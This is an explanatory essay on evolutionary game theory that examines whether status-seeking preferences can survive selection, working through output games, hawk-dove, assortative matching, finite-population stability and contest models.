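# Can Status-Seeking Preferences Survive Natural Selection? Rank, Relative Payoff and Evolutionary Stability

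## Utility, fitness and what it means for a preference to survive

A status-seeking preference is a wish to do better than other people, beyond any wish to do well. Economists have long suspected that people hold such preferences, and survey answers suggest they do. In 1998 Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between two situations: earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000, or earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both. They asked similar questions about other goods and qualities. Truyts (2008), in *Social Status in Economic Theory*, reports that for some of these up to 80 per cent of respondents preferred having less, as long as they had more than others. The share was largest for attractiveness and intelligence, lower for income, and smallest for workload and vacation time, at almost 20 per cent.

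Anyone who picks the first income gives up $50,000 a year. If resources help people to survive and raise children, such a person seems likely to leave fewer descendants than someone who takes the larger sum and ignores the neighbours. Researchers can check this reasoning with evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out when the success of each depends on what others do. Selection removes status concerns in some models and favours them in others, depending on how many players there are, what they know about one another and how payoffs turn into offspring.

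All of these models distinguish fitness from utility. Fitness, or material payoff, is the resources or offspring a player actually obtains, and selection acts on it. Utility is what a player tries to maximise. Someone who gives up resources to see a rival fail gains utility but loses fitness. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes preferences as the proximate driver of behaviour and natural selection as the ultimate one. Alger adds that economists do not mean literally that people maximise utility. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers, and it can describe their choices even if they never calculate anything.

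Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, note that economists seldom model reproduction explicitly and instead use material payoff as a simplified measure of fitness, whether children inherit a trait through genes or acquire it through culture. They think this assumption merits closer examination. It matters a good deal for status, because payoff fails as a measure of fitness if the number of offspring depends on how a person's payoff ranks among competitors' payoffs.

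### The indirect evolutionary approach

In classic evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, each individual is born with a fixed strategy and plays it, so preferences have no role. Standard economics assumes that people act on their preferences but doesn't explain where those preferences come from. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari combined the two approaches in 1992, in a simple two-player game in which a taste for reciprocity was stable. Güth and Kliemt (1998) named the method in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*.

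Models of preference evolution work as a loop. A person inherits a utility function and, on meeting others in a game, chooses the action that maximises it. The modeller usually assumes that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player would want to change their action alone. Their actions yield material payoffs, which may have little to do with what the players wanted. Types with higher average payoffs then become more common, and the next round starts from the new shares. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) still uses this loop and places no restriction on how utility relates to payoff. A type may care about its own payoff, the pair's total payoff, or just playing a favourite action. On the usual interpretation, behaviour adjusts quickly and the shares of types adjust slowly, which is why modellers compare fitness at equilibrium.

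In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt illustrate the approach with a game of trust. If the first mover refuses to trust, the first mover gets a payoff of s and the second mover gets 0. If the first mover trusts, the second mover can reward the trust, which gives 1 to the first mover and r to the second, or exploit it, which gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both s and r lie between 0 and 1. Second movers differ in the strength of their conscience, a number m that they subtract from the utility of exploiting. Those whose m exceeds 1 − r prefer to reward, and those with a weaker conscience exploit. Fitness depends on the payoffs but not on m, so an exploiter with a slightly bad conscience still gets the full 1, while a second mover who rewards trust gets only r.

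If first movers can see m, they trust only the conscientious, who collect r each time while the others collect 0, so conscience spreads. If m is hidden, first movers can rely only on the share p of conscientious people in the population, so they trust everyone when p is above s and no one when it is below. While they trust everyone, exploiters collect 1 and the conscientious collect r, so conscience declines. Once p falls below s, trust stops, all second movers collect 0, and selection no longer favors either type. A preference that lowers its holder's payoff each time they reward trust can therefore still spread, provided it changes how other people treat the holder.

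### Evolutionarily stable and neutrally stable types

The standard test of survival starts with a population in which everyone has the same type, the resident, and adds a small share ε of another type, the mutant. Take first the simple case in which a type is just a fixed action. Let w(x, y) be the fitness of someone who plays x against someone who plays y, and let pairs form at random in a very large population. The resident action x is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant y, residents have a higher average fitness than mutants whenever ε is small enough. The two averages are

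for residents: (1 − ε) · w(x, x) + ε · w(x, y)

for mutants: (1 − ε) · w(y, x) + ε · w(y, y)

Since nearly everyone is a resident, a mutant dies out if it earns less against residents than they earn against each other, or w(y, x) < w(x, x), and invades if it earns more. The rare meetings with mutants affect the outcome only if w(y, x) = w(x, x).

The test for preferences is the same, except that the actions are now those each type chooses in equilibrium. This complicates the test because the arrival of mutants may change what the residents do, and there may be several equilibria. Alger and Weibull call a resident preference evolutionarily stable only if it earns strictly more than every rare mutant in every equilibrium. A preference is unstable if even one mutant earns more than the residents in one equilibrium, as long as it does so at every small population share.

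A neutrally stable resident earns at least as much as any rare mutant, but mutants that earn the same as the resident may linger. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, point out that many games of interest to economists have only neutrally stable strategies. A coordination game shows how such a tie can arise. Two players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Suppose everyone is selfish and plays *a*, and a mutant arrives who always plays *a*. The mutant earns 2, the same as the residents. In the game's other equilibria the residents do at least as well as this mutant, so it never gains on them, but nothing drives it out of a population that plays *a*.

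Status concerns can persist in the same way. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who maximises their own payoff makes the same choices as one who maximises their lead over the opponent. The same is true if neither player can affect the other's payoff, because a player who wants the other to do badly can't do anything about it. When several preferences lead to the same behaviour, none can strictly beat all the others, so Alger and Weibull state their stability results against mutants that behave differently from the residents. Whether selection eliminates a status-seeking preference therefore depends on the situations where it changes what people do.

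### Who meets whom, and what they know

Under random matching, players are repeatedly drawn by chance from a population into pairs or small groups. Under whole-population play, which biologists call "playing the field", every member of the population takes part in the same game, as when all the boats on a lake fish from one stock. The difference matters for status-seeking because whether a type that harms its opponents grows or shrinks depends mostly on how its fitness compares with that of the rest of the population. In a large population, harming an opponent in a random pair leaves the rest unaffected, whereas harming opponents in whole-population play lowers the fitness of the competitors themselves.

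This difference need not matter much in large populations. *Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models* shows that, if fitness varies smoothly enough, an evolutionarily stable strategy under whole-population play corresponds to a symmetric Nash equilibrium, much as it does under random pairwise matching, and that this remains approximately true in finite populations. In a small population, however, a lone mutant never meets its own type, while each resident may meet the mutant, so the two face different opponents even under random matching. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, redefined stability to account for this. Under the new definition, a stable strategy can involve spite, which means accepting a loss in order to impose a larger loss on others.

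The effect of a preference also depends on whether opponents can see it. With visible types, players know the preferences of those they meet, and each pair settles on an equilibrium that suits their two utility functions. With hidden types, they know at most how common each preference is in the population, so a player has to treat every opponent alike. A visible preference can therefore affect what the opponent does as well as what its holder does, which is how conscience benefited its holder in the game of trust. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, already allowed for both cases in a model of people who return harm for harm. Most real encounters presumably fall between the two, and Alger and Weibull say that theorists know less about these intermediate cases.

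Nearly all of this work assumes that players are matched at random. Wang and Wu instead let players choose their partners, and they find that purely selfish preferences can then fail even though everyone is free to leave a bad match.

### Three meanings of rank dependence

Writers use "rank-dependent" and "relative" for three different things, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

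A rank preference depends on one's place in the order of outcomes, whatever the size of the gaps. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) writes it as

v(c, r), with r = G(c)

where c is a person's own consumption and G(c) is the share of the population that consumes c or less. If five people have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the one with 40 has rank 4/5. Raise the top figure from 50 to 5,000 and that rank is still 4/5.

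The economist Robert Frank used the same kind of formula in 1985. Truyts points out that it gives everybody the highest possible rank when they all consume the same amount, so nobody has a reason to try to pull ahead. Hopkins and Kornienko later fixed this by averaging the share of people at or below one's own level with the share strictly below it. With equal weights, everyone in a population of equals has rank 1/2 and can raise it by pulling ahead. Between two players, the purest rank preference then amounts to 1 for finishing ahead, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for finishing behind.

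A relative-payoff preference depends on the size of the gap or ratio between one's own payoff and that of others. The oldest version in Truyts's review, which James Duesenberry proposed in 1949, makes utility a function of a ratio,

own consumption ÷ weighted sum of other people's consumption

where the weights express how much each of the others matters to the person making the comparison. The version with a gap subtracts instead of dividing: own payoff minus some multiple of the opponent's. With either formula utility changes smoothly as payoffs change. A rank preference makes utility jump at the moment of overtaking and, as far as status goes, stay flat everywhere else. Someone who leads by 10 to 9 has the same rank as someone who leads by 10 to 1, but a much smaller gap. Answers to Solnick and Hemenway's income question fit both kinds of preference, because the $50,000 option offers the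 higher place and also the better ratio.

The remaining meaning comes from the theory of choice under risk, where "rank-dependent expected utility" describes a person who weights the possible outcomes of their own gamble by their order from worst to best, with no other people involved.

### The output game

As an example, suppose two firms choose outputs x and y at the same time. Production costs nothing and every unit sells at the price 1 − x − y, so the first firm earns x(1 − x − y) and the second earns y(1 − x − y). This is the simplest case of the Cournot duopoly, a standard model of two competing producers that Alger and Weibull discuss with general demand and costs.

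A selfish firm that expects its rival to produce y does best by producing (1 − y)/2. If both firms reason this way, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. If each held its output to 1/4 instead, the price would rise to 1/2 and each would earn 1/8. But selfish firms would not stay at 1/4, since the best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, which earns 9/64 rather than 8/64. The outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best reply is to cut its output by half as much.

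Now let a firm care about its rival's profit as well. Its utility is

own payoff − θ × opponent's payoff

The status weight is θ. At θ = 0 the firm is selfish, and at θ = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two profits. In between, it in effect puts a weight of 1 − θ on its own profit and θ on the difference. Alger and other writers on altruism use the opposite sign, so a positive number means goodwill and a negative one means spite.

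With this utility, a firm's best output when its rival produces y is (1 − (1 − θ)y)/2, which is larger the more the firm minds its rival's success. At θ = 1, it is 1/2 whatever the rival produces. When two firms with the same θ meet, each produces 1/(3 − θ) and earns (1 − θ)/(3 − θ)².

| Status weight θ of both firms | Output of each | Fitness of each |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (counts the rival's profit as its own) | 1/4 | 1/8 |
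| 0 (selfish) | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/25 |
| 1 (cares only about the difference) | 1/2 | 0 |

Two firms that care only about the difference push the price down to zero. Neither makes any money, and neither gets ahead.

A lone status-seeker among selfish firms does better than that, but still earns less than selfish firms earn against one another. Suppose types are hidden, so the selfish rival still produces 1/3. The status-seeker then produces 1/3 + θ/6, which lowers its own profit by θ²/36 and its rival's by θ/18, compared with behaving selfishly. At θ = 1/10, the rival's loss is twenty times the status-seeker's. At θ = 1, it is only twice as large: the status-seeker earns 1/12 and the rival 1/18. The status-seeker earns more than its rival, but less than the 1/9 that selfish firms elsewhere in the population earn when they meet one another. As long as the rival's output stays fixed,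 any θ above 0 lowers its holder's fitness, so selection works against the preference.

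## The case that selection removes status concerns in large anonymous populations

The rival's output stays fixed if the rival can't tell a status-seeker from a selfish firm and status-seekers are so rare that it has no reason to expect one. Both conditions hold in a large population where strangers meet at random and know nothing of each other's preferences. Everyone there treats a status-seeker like anybody else, so the preference can affect its holder's fitness only through the holder's own action. The selfish residents already choose the action that earns the most against one another. If no other action does equally well, any newcomer who acts differently earns less.

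In the output game, a firm that produces y against a rival producing 1/3 earns

y(2/3 − y) = 1/9 − (y − 1/3)²

A status-seeker's loss of θ²/36 is therefore the square of its overshoot, θ/6. An altruistic firm with weight −θ falls short of 1/3 by the same amount and loses just as much.

The status-seeker still hurts its rival more than itself, and one might expect this to help it. It doesn't, because in a large population both types run into status-seekers equally often. Suppose they make up a share ε of all firms. The output that any firm can expect from its rival is then

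m = 1/(3 − εθ)

which is 1/3 when there are no status-seekers and rises as they become more common. A selfish firm produces (1 − m)/2, the best reply to m. A status-seeker produces θm/2 more than that, and on average earns θ²m²/4 less. The difference is positive at every ε, so status-seekers fall behind whether they are rare or common. Among firms that all have θ = 1 and earn nothing, a single selfish newcomer could produce 1/4 and earn 1/16.

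### Why weak status concerns disappear slowly

A selfish firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit. The profit curve is flat at that point, so small departures reduce profit very little. The loss is θ²/4 of the 1/9 that residents earn, so cutting θ to a tenth cuts the loss to a hundredth. If profit is the only source of fitness and offspring are proportional to it, the ratio of rare status-seekers to selfish firms shrinks by a fraction θ²/4 in each generation.

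| Status weight θ | Output against selfish rivals | Share of fitness lost | Generations until status-seekers are half as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.335 | 0.0025% | about 27,700 |
| 1/10 | 0.350 | 0.25% | about 277 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 6.25% | about 11 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 25% | between 2 and 3 |

If only a tenth of a firm's fitness comes from the game, the weaker types take about ten times as long to decline. So the argument that selection removes status concerns is strong for people who care only about beating others, but much weaker for people who care about it a little.

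Small advantages can also preserve weak status concerns. Suppose a status weight of θ brings an unrelated fitness benefit of bθ. If b is positive, this benefit exceeds the loss of θ²/36 whenever θ is between 0 and 36b, so status-seekers in that range can invade a selfish population. Anyone who thinks selection removes all status concern has to argue that b is zero or negative, and the output game doesn't determine b.

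### The general results

The same reasoning applies to many other games. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studies a society that splits into subgroups whose members play a game without seeing one another's preferences. Types that earn more grow faster. The paper finds that selfish preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning they recover from a small invasion. In a large set of environments they are also globally stable, meaning they take over even from a very different starting mix. Both results require many subgroups. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) explains that each subgroup has to be small relative to the population, which leaves players very uncertain about whom they will meet.

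Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied which behaviour can last when players meet at random to play a two-person game. If players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Conversely, every strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone would do worse, is stable. Two firms with the same status weight θ each produce 1/(3 − θ), which is an equilibrium in material payoffs only at θ = 0. However, the theorem restricts only behaviour, so it is compatible with any motive that leads to equilibrium behaviour.

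Tu and Juang extended this work to players with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, who come from separate populations. Fitness-maximisers again have the advantage when preferences are hidden, but some of the results require preferences to be completely hidden. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, but it stops being stable if players have any chance of observing preferences. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, found that selection can push even a very large population towards ill will in a model where players respond to one another's known preferences.

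*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) proves the theorem that applies most directly to the output game. It allows utility to be any continuous function of the two players' actions, whether or not it is linked to fitness, so spite, envy, altruism and a simple preference for some action all compete. When types are hidden and matching is random, selfishness is evolutionarily stable against every type that acts differently, provided that a selfish player has only one best reply to selfish residents' actions.

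The proof starts with the limiting case in which the mutants' share of the population is zero. Mutants then earn strictly less than residents because they depart from the unique best reply. When their share is small but positive, residents may adjust their behaviour a little, but payoffs change continuously with actions, so mutants still earn less if their share is small enough.

Alger and Weibull also proved a converse, which matters for a population already made up of status-seekers. Assume that for every possible action there is some type that always prefers it. Then, under random matching, a resident type is unstable if it settles on a single action that isn't a best reply to itself in material payoffs. Firms with θ above 0 settle on too high an output, so a mutant can invade if it happens to like producing the quantity that is the best reply to that output. The mutant doesn't have to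 be selfish or even understand the market.

These results do not depend on firms meeting in pairs. Suppose n firms share a market, the price equals 1 minus their total output, and one firm subtracts θ times its rivals' average profit from its own. Selfish firms produce 1/(n + 1) each, and the status-seeker produces θ/(2(n + 1)) more than that. It again loses a fraction θ²/4 of its profit, whatever the number of firms. If it instead subtracts θ times the sum of its rivals' profits, the loss grows quickly with n, and with ten firms it is 81 times as large as when the firm uses the average.

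Lahkar (2019), in *Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games*, studied games played by a whole population instead of small groups, with so many players that no single one affects the total. Selfish players have the highest fitness under any distribution of types, so a class of evolutionary dynamics eliminates all the others. Lahkar applied the result to altruists and to people who follow a version of Kant's moral rule, but not to status-seekers. The applications were a public goods game and the tragedy of the commons, where people overuse a shared resource.

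Selection also seems to remove a spiteful type. Suppose the boats on a lake catch X on average, and a boat that catches x earns x(1 − X) − x²/2. A selfish crew catches 1 − X. Each boat's catch also slightly reduces what every other boat earns, and the total damage across the fleet is xX. A spiteful crew that counts θ times this damage as a gain catches 1 − X + θX and earns (θX)²/2 less than a selfish crew. Since all crews face the same X, the spiteful ones have lower fitness however many of them there are.

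In *Survival of altruistic preferences in a large population public goods game*, Bandhu and Lahkar (2023) later showed that altruism can avoid the fate Lahkar's result implies. They added institutions that let people benefit materially from the good they do for others. If these institutions are strong enough, altruism survives and spreads. For spite to survive in a similar way, an institution would have to materially reward people for the harm they cause, or at least spare them their share of it.

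### Status-seekers who act like selfish players

Most people who want to be ahead don't enjoy damage as such, and this makes a difference on the lake. Take a crew whose utility is its own payoff minus θ times the fleet's average. One boat can't change the average, so the crew does best by earning as much as it can, and it catches 1 − X like everyone else. A crew that cares about its rank does the same, because higher earnings never lower its place. These crews have exactly the fitness of selfish ones, and selection neither spreads nor removes their preferences. (The equivalence can fail if the crew compares only part of what contributes to fitness. People who compete over income alone may give up sleep or health for it, and then they do lose.)

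In small groups the behaviour of the two types can coincide even though each player has a large effect on the other. Alger and Weibull use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. A selfish player defects, gaining 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. For someone with status weight θ, the gains in utility from defecting are

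against a cooperator: (7 − 2θ) − (5 − 5θ) = 2 + 3θ

against a defector: (3 − 3θ) − (2 − 7θ) = 1 + 4θ

Caring about status gives this player another reason to defect, which a selfish player does anyway. Both types defect in every match and earn the same payoff, so a selfish mutant would have no advantage in a population made up entirely of people who care only about beating their opponents.

Such imitators, which Alger and Weibull call "behavioral alikes", exist in every game. In the output game, one example is a firm that just likes producing 1/3. Tu and Juang therefore define stability in a way that allows residents and their imitators to coexist, and ask which outcomes last rather than which preferences do.

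Status-seekers can also escape selection while behaving unlike any selfish individual. In the hawk-dove game, two players contest a prize worth 2. Two doves share it and get 1 each, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two hawks fight and lose 1 each on average. Selfish players will mix the two actions only if half of all opponents play hawk, in which case either action earns 1/2. Anyone with a positive status weight strictly prefers hawk at that point. If a fifth of the population are status-seekers who always play hawk, selfish players play hawk three-eighths of the time, which brings the overall share of hawk play back to half, and everyone still earns 1/2. Because both types earn the same, selection favors neither until status-seekers make up more than half of the population.

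This doesn't contradict Alger and Weibull's theorem, because the theorem requires selfish players to have only one best reply, and here they have more than one. But that requirement excludes every case where the selfish equilibrium is a mixture of strategies, and in those cases people with a fixed taste for one of the strategies may survive.

The prisoner's dilemma protects status preferences less than it seems to, because people play more than one kind of game in their lives. Someone who gives status the same weight in every encounter, and plays output games in a tenth of them and prisoner's dilemmas in the rest, still loses θ²/36 in that tenth. Equivalence protects the preference only if it holds in almost all encounters, or if people feel the urge to compete only where acting on it is harmless.

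Differences in complexity can also break ties in material payoffs. The model in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* penalises complicated strategies. With a single game, selection then favours a simple type that always takes the same action over one that works out what maximises its utility. Across many games, having a separate rule for each adds complexity, and if the penalty is large enough, maximising one utility function that takes account of others is stable again. Whether such penalties would favour status-seeking over selfishness depends on which is less complex, and the theorems about hidden preferences don't address that.

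### When like meets like

Random matching is the least realistic of the assumptions so far. Alger and Weibull point out that it requires a trait to spread independently of who interacts with whom. People learn from their parents and neighbours and also interact with them, so someone with a rare trait will often meet others who have it.

They measure this with an index of assortativity, σ. It is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, as mutants become very rare. Under random matching σ is 0. Between siblings it is 1/2, because a sibling of someone with a rare inherited trait has an even chance of sharing it. For a given σ, the type that is stable against everyone who acts differently (with a condition on best replies as before) maximises

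(1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The left-hand term is ordinary self-interest. The other is what the player would earn if the opponent did the same as the player, and Alger and Weibull call it Kantian, after Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everyone to act.

In the output game such firms produce 1/(3 + σ) each. Siblings would produce 2/7, less than the selfish 1/3, and earn more for it. Status-seekers produce 1/(3 − θ), so assortment moves behaviour in the opposite direction from a status concern. It also makes the concern much more costly. A rare mutant that produces d more than its selfish rivals now earns

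1/9 − σd/3 − (1 + σ)d²

The middle term comes from meeting other mutants, who overproduce too. It is proportional to d rather than d², so even slight overproduction now causes an appreciable loss. Under random matching, a status weight of 1/10 leads to d = 1/60, and at that value a σ of only 1/10 roughly triples the loss.

The Kantian concern also differs from altruism, though both lower output here. A fully Kantian firm produces 1/4 whatever it expects from its rival, because it considers only what would happen if both did the same. An altruistic firm that counts the rival's profit as its own produces 1/2 − y, where y is the rival's output, so it produces less when its rival produces more. Status concerns and altruism both depend on how payoffs are distributed between the players, but the Kantian term doesn't include the other player's payoff.

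Assortment therefore undermines selfishness without helping status-seekers. Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extended the analysis to groups of any size. Self-interest is evolutionarily unstable there once a rare mutant has some chance of finding another mutant in its group, provided that selfish players behave differently from the favoured Kantian type. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the Kantian type also defects as long as σ is below 1/4, so neither selfish players nor status-seekers who defect alongside them are at a disadvantage.

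Selection would favour overproduction only if σ were negative, meaning that mutants met their own type less often than residents met mutants. That can't happen in an infinite population, because residents almost never meet a rare mutant. It can happen in a small one, where a lone mutant never meets its own type.

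## The case that small populations reward beating others

If N firms are repeatedly paired at random and one of them is a mutant, each resident plays the mutant in one of every N − 1 games, on average. The harm the mutant does falls entirely on the residents, which lowers the average payoff the mutant must exceed to spread. This effect is negligible in a population of a million, but in a population of five each resident plays a quarter of its games against the mutant.

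Schaffer's test of stability compares the average material payoffs of the two types. If residents play x and the mutant plays y, these are

for the mutant: π(y, x)

for a resident: (N − 2)/(N − 1) · π(x, x) + 1/(N − 1) · π(x, y)

The action x is stable if no y gives the mutant more than the residents get. Moving the resident's last term to the mutant's side turns this into a condition on a single expression,

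π(y, x) − 1/(N − 1) · π(x, y)

which has to be at its largest when y = x. The expression is the utility of a status-seeker with θ = 1/(N − 1). Selection counts only material payoffs here, and yet it favours people who act as though they minded their opponents' success.

The same steps work for larger groups. If groups of n form at random in a population of N, a resident shares a group with the mutant with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). This probability is the weight on the average payoff of the mutant's co-players. For groups of five from a population of 21, the weight is 1/5. If the whole population plays together, n equals N and the weight is 1.

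In the output game, two firms with status weight θ each produce 1/(3 − θ), so setting θ = 1/(N − 1) gives the stable output for random pairs.

| Population size N | Weight θ = 1/(N − 1) | Stable output | Fitness of each firm | Largest lead of one status-seeker among selfish firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.0800 | 6.25% |
| 11 | 1/10 | 0.345 | 0.1070 | 0.25% |
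| 101 | 1/100 | 0.334 | 0.1107 | 0.0025% |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.333 | 0.1111 | none |

The last column is a share of the 1/9 that selfish firms earn against one another, and it assumes that they keep producing 1/3. A status-seeker that produces d more than this lowers its own profit by d² and its rival's by d/3. Averaged over all N − 1 residents, the rival's loss is d/(3(N − 1)). The status-seeker therefore earns more than the average resident if d is below 1/(3(N − 1)), or equivalently if its status weight is below 2/(N − 1). Strong status concerns are thus a disadvantage even in a small population. Among ten selfish firms, one that cares only about the difference between its profit and its rival's loses 1/36, while the residents lose 1/180 on average.

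The lead shrinks with the square of the population size, which weakens the argument more than one would expect from the stable outputs. Chance also matters most in small populations. By a common rule of thumb in population genetics, selection reliably overcomes chance differences in the number of offspring only if an advantage is well above 1/N. For eleven firms, 1/N is 9 per cent, while the lead is 0.25 per cent. With random pairs in the output game, the lead is below 1/N at every population size. Selection therefore favours a weak concern for status, but chance will usually decide the outcome.

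Schaffer also found that players in the hawk-dove game play hawk more often in a finite population than in an infinite one, especially when the population is small. With the same payoffs as in the earlier example, the stable share of hawk play in a population of N players is N/(2(N − 2)). This is 61 per cent for eleven players and 51 per cent for 101, compared with 50 per cent in an infinite population. With four players or fewer, everyone always plays hawk.

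The correction can matter even in a large population if mutants can harm residents without lowering their own payoff, as Neill (2004) showed in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*. In Neill's example, residents get 2 against one another, and a mutant also gets 2 against a resident but leaves the resident with 0. Two mutants who meet lose 1 each. Under the usual test for infinite populations, the residents are stable because mutants do badly against each other. But a lone mutant never meets another mutant, so it earns 2 while the residents average slightly less, however many of them there are. Mutants gain until there are three of them. When mutants and residents do equally well against residents, a rare mutant invades whenever it earns more than the resident it is playing. Its advantage in this example is only 1/(N − 1) of the residents' payoff, though, so chance, which Neill's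 model leaves out, could easily eliminate the mutant.

### When everyone shares one market

Under whole-population play the weight stays at 1 however large the population becomes. Suppose N firms sell in one market, where the price is 1 minus their total output. If one firm produces y and the others produce x each, its lead over any of them is

(y − x) · price

since they all sell at the same price and differ only in quantity. As long as the price is positive, whoever sells more earns more. An overproducer lowers the price for everyone, itself included, but it still finishes ahead. Nobody can get ahead once each firm produces 1/N. The price is then zero, which is also what production costs. A firm that changes its output to y falls behind the others by (y − 1/N)², whether y is higher or lower. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome, and they usually expect it only from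 firms too small to affect the price.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this kind of reasoning against Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs to survive. A firm with market power can give up some profit, and so reduce its own chance of survival, but still be more likely to survive than its rivals if they lose even more.

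Firms don't need to care about their rivals, or even understand the market, to arrive at the competitive outcome. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed this in 1997 with a model of imitation. Every so often a firm reviews its output and copies the firm that made the highest profit, and on rare occasions a firm picks an output by mistake. Suppose all firms produce some x other than 1/N, and one of them happens to try 1/N. Its lead over the others is

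(N − 1) · (1/N − x)²

which is positive for every such x, so the others copy it. A single mistake is enough to reach the competitive output from anywhere. A single mistake is not enough to leave it, because any firm that deviates alone earns less than the rest and nobody copies it. As mistakes become rarer, the firms therefore spend almost all their time at the competitive output.

Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including contests and the use of common resources. *The evolution of Walrasian behavior in oligopolies* (2000) shows that, in such markets generally, the single outputs that pass Schaffer's test for stability in a finite population are the same as the symmetric competitive equilibria.

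The result depends on what the firms compare. A firm that remembers earlier profits can notice that everyone earned more before the overproduction began, and copying the best result it remembers may take it back to a lower output. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, found that with just one period of memory, any output between the selfish and the competitive level can be a long-run outcome. Small differences in fixed costs also matter, because a firm may then look successful for reasons unrelated to its output. According to *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008), with even the slightest such difference, every outcome in which all firms choose the same output recurs some of the time. If firms copy successful firms in other markets instead of their own rivals, harming a rival no longer makes a firm look successful, and imitation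 leads back to the selfish equilibrium.

### Payoff leads as a zero-sum game

For two players who make up the whole population, Schaffer's test has a simple form. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, define the lead of a player who chooses x against y as

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x)

A game with these leads as payoffs is zero-sum, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. An action x is stable if Δ(x, y) is at least zero for every y, so no opponent can get ahead of a player who uses it. An opponent who also plays x gets a lead of exactly zero, so x is a best reply to itself. In a zero-sum game, a pair of actions that are best replies to each other is a saddle point, meaning that neither player can raise their own lead by changing their action alone. The stable actions are therefore exactly those that two players would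 choose at a saddle point if each cared only about their lead.

Such an action need not exist. In rock-paper-scissors every action loses to some other action, and Duersch and colleagues show that a game with finitely many actions lacks a stable one only if its leads have this pattern. With just two actions the pattern can't arise. In the output game the lead is

x(1 − x) − y(1 − y)

so a firm gets the best lead by maximising x(1 − x), which gives 1/2 whatever the rival does.

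The same calculation has harsher consequences for cooperation. Suppose two people each give up something of their own to provide a public good that benefits both equally. The shared benefit doesn't change the difference between their payoffs, so whoever gives up less finishes ahead. The stable action is therefore to contribute as little as possible, however valuable the good. The same holds for a joint task where the result depends on whoever works less. If the result of working hard is worth more to each person than the effort, two selfish people who both work hard have no reason to stop, but either could get ahead of the other by slacking off first.

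A stable action can even be one that no selfish player would ever choose. In an example by Duersch and colleagues, two players get 4 each if both choose *A* and nothing if both choose *B*. If they choose differently, the *B* player gets 2 and the *A* player gets 1. A player always earns more by choosing *A*, whatever the other does, but in a population of two only *B* is stable, and both players end up with nothing. Among three people matched in pairs, a lone *B* player earns 2 while the *A* players average 2.5, so *A* is stable too. With four or more people, *B* is no longer stable.

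Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add that stable actions are often the same as the long-run outcome of copying the best performer. They also note that every symmetric zero-sum game is the game of leads for some other symmetric game, so results about one class apply to the other.

### Overspending in contests

In 1980 Gordon Tullock described a contest in which each player spends money for a chance at a prize worth V and wins with a probability equal to their share of total spending. Lobbying for a government licence is a typical case. In groups of n, selfish players spend V(n − 1)/n² each. With a weight of (n − 1)/(N − 1) on the co-players' average payoff, the stable amount is

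V(n − 1)/n² · N/(N − 1)

Spending rises by a factor of N/(N − 1), where N is the population size, regardless of how many individuals compete in each group. It doubles in a population of two and rises by 10 per cent in a population of eleven. If the whole population competes for one prize, total spending equals the value of the prize, so the average gain is zero.

Players can even spend more together than the prize is worth if their chances depend more sharply on spending. Suppose the population consists of two people and each wins with a probability proportional to their spending raised to the power 3/2. The stable amount for each to spend is then three-quarters of the prize's value, so each loses V/4 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but the other would then win the prize and come out V/4 ahead.

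The payment rule also matters. Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, studied contests where the losers pay nothing. Stable spending in these contests is again higher than selfish spending, but it never exceeds the value of the prize.

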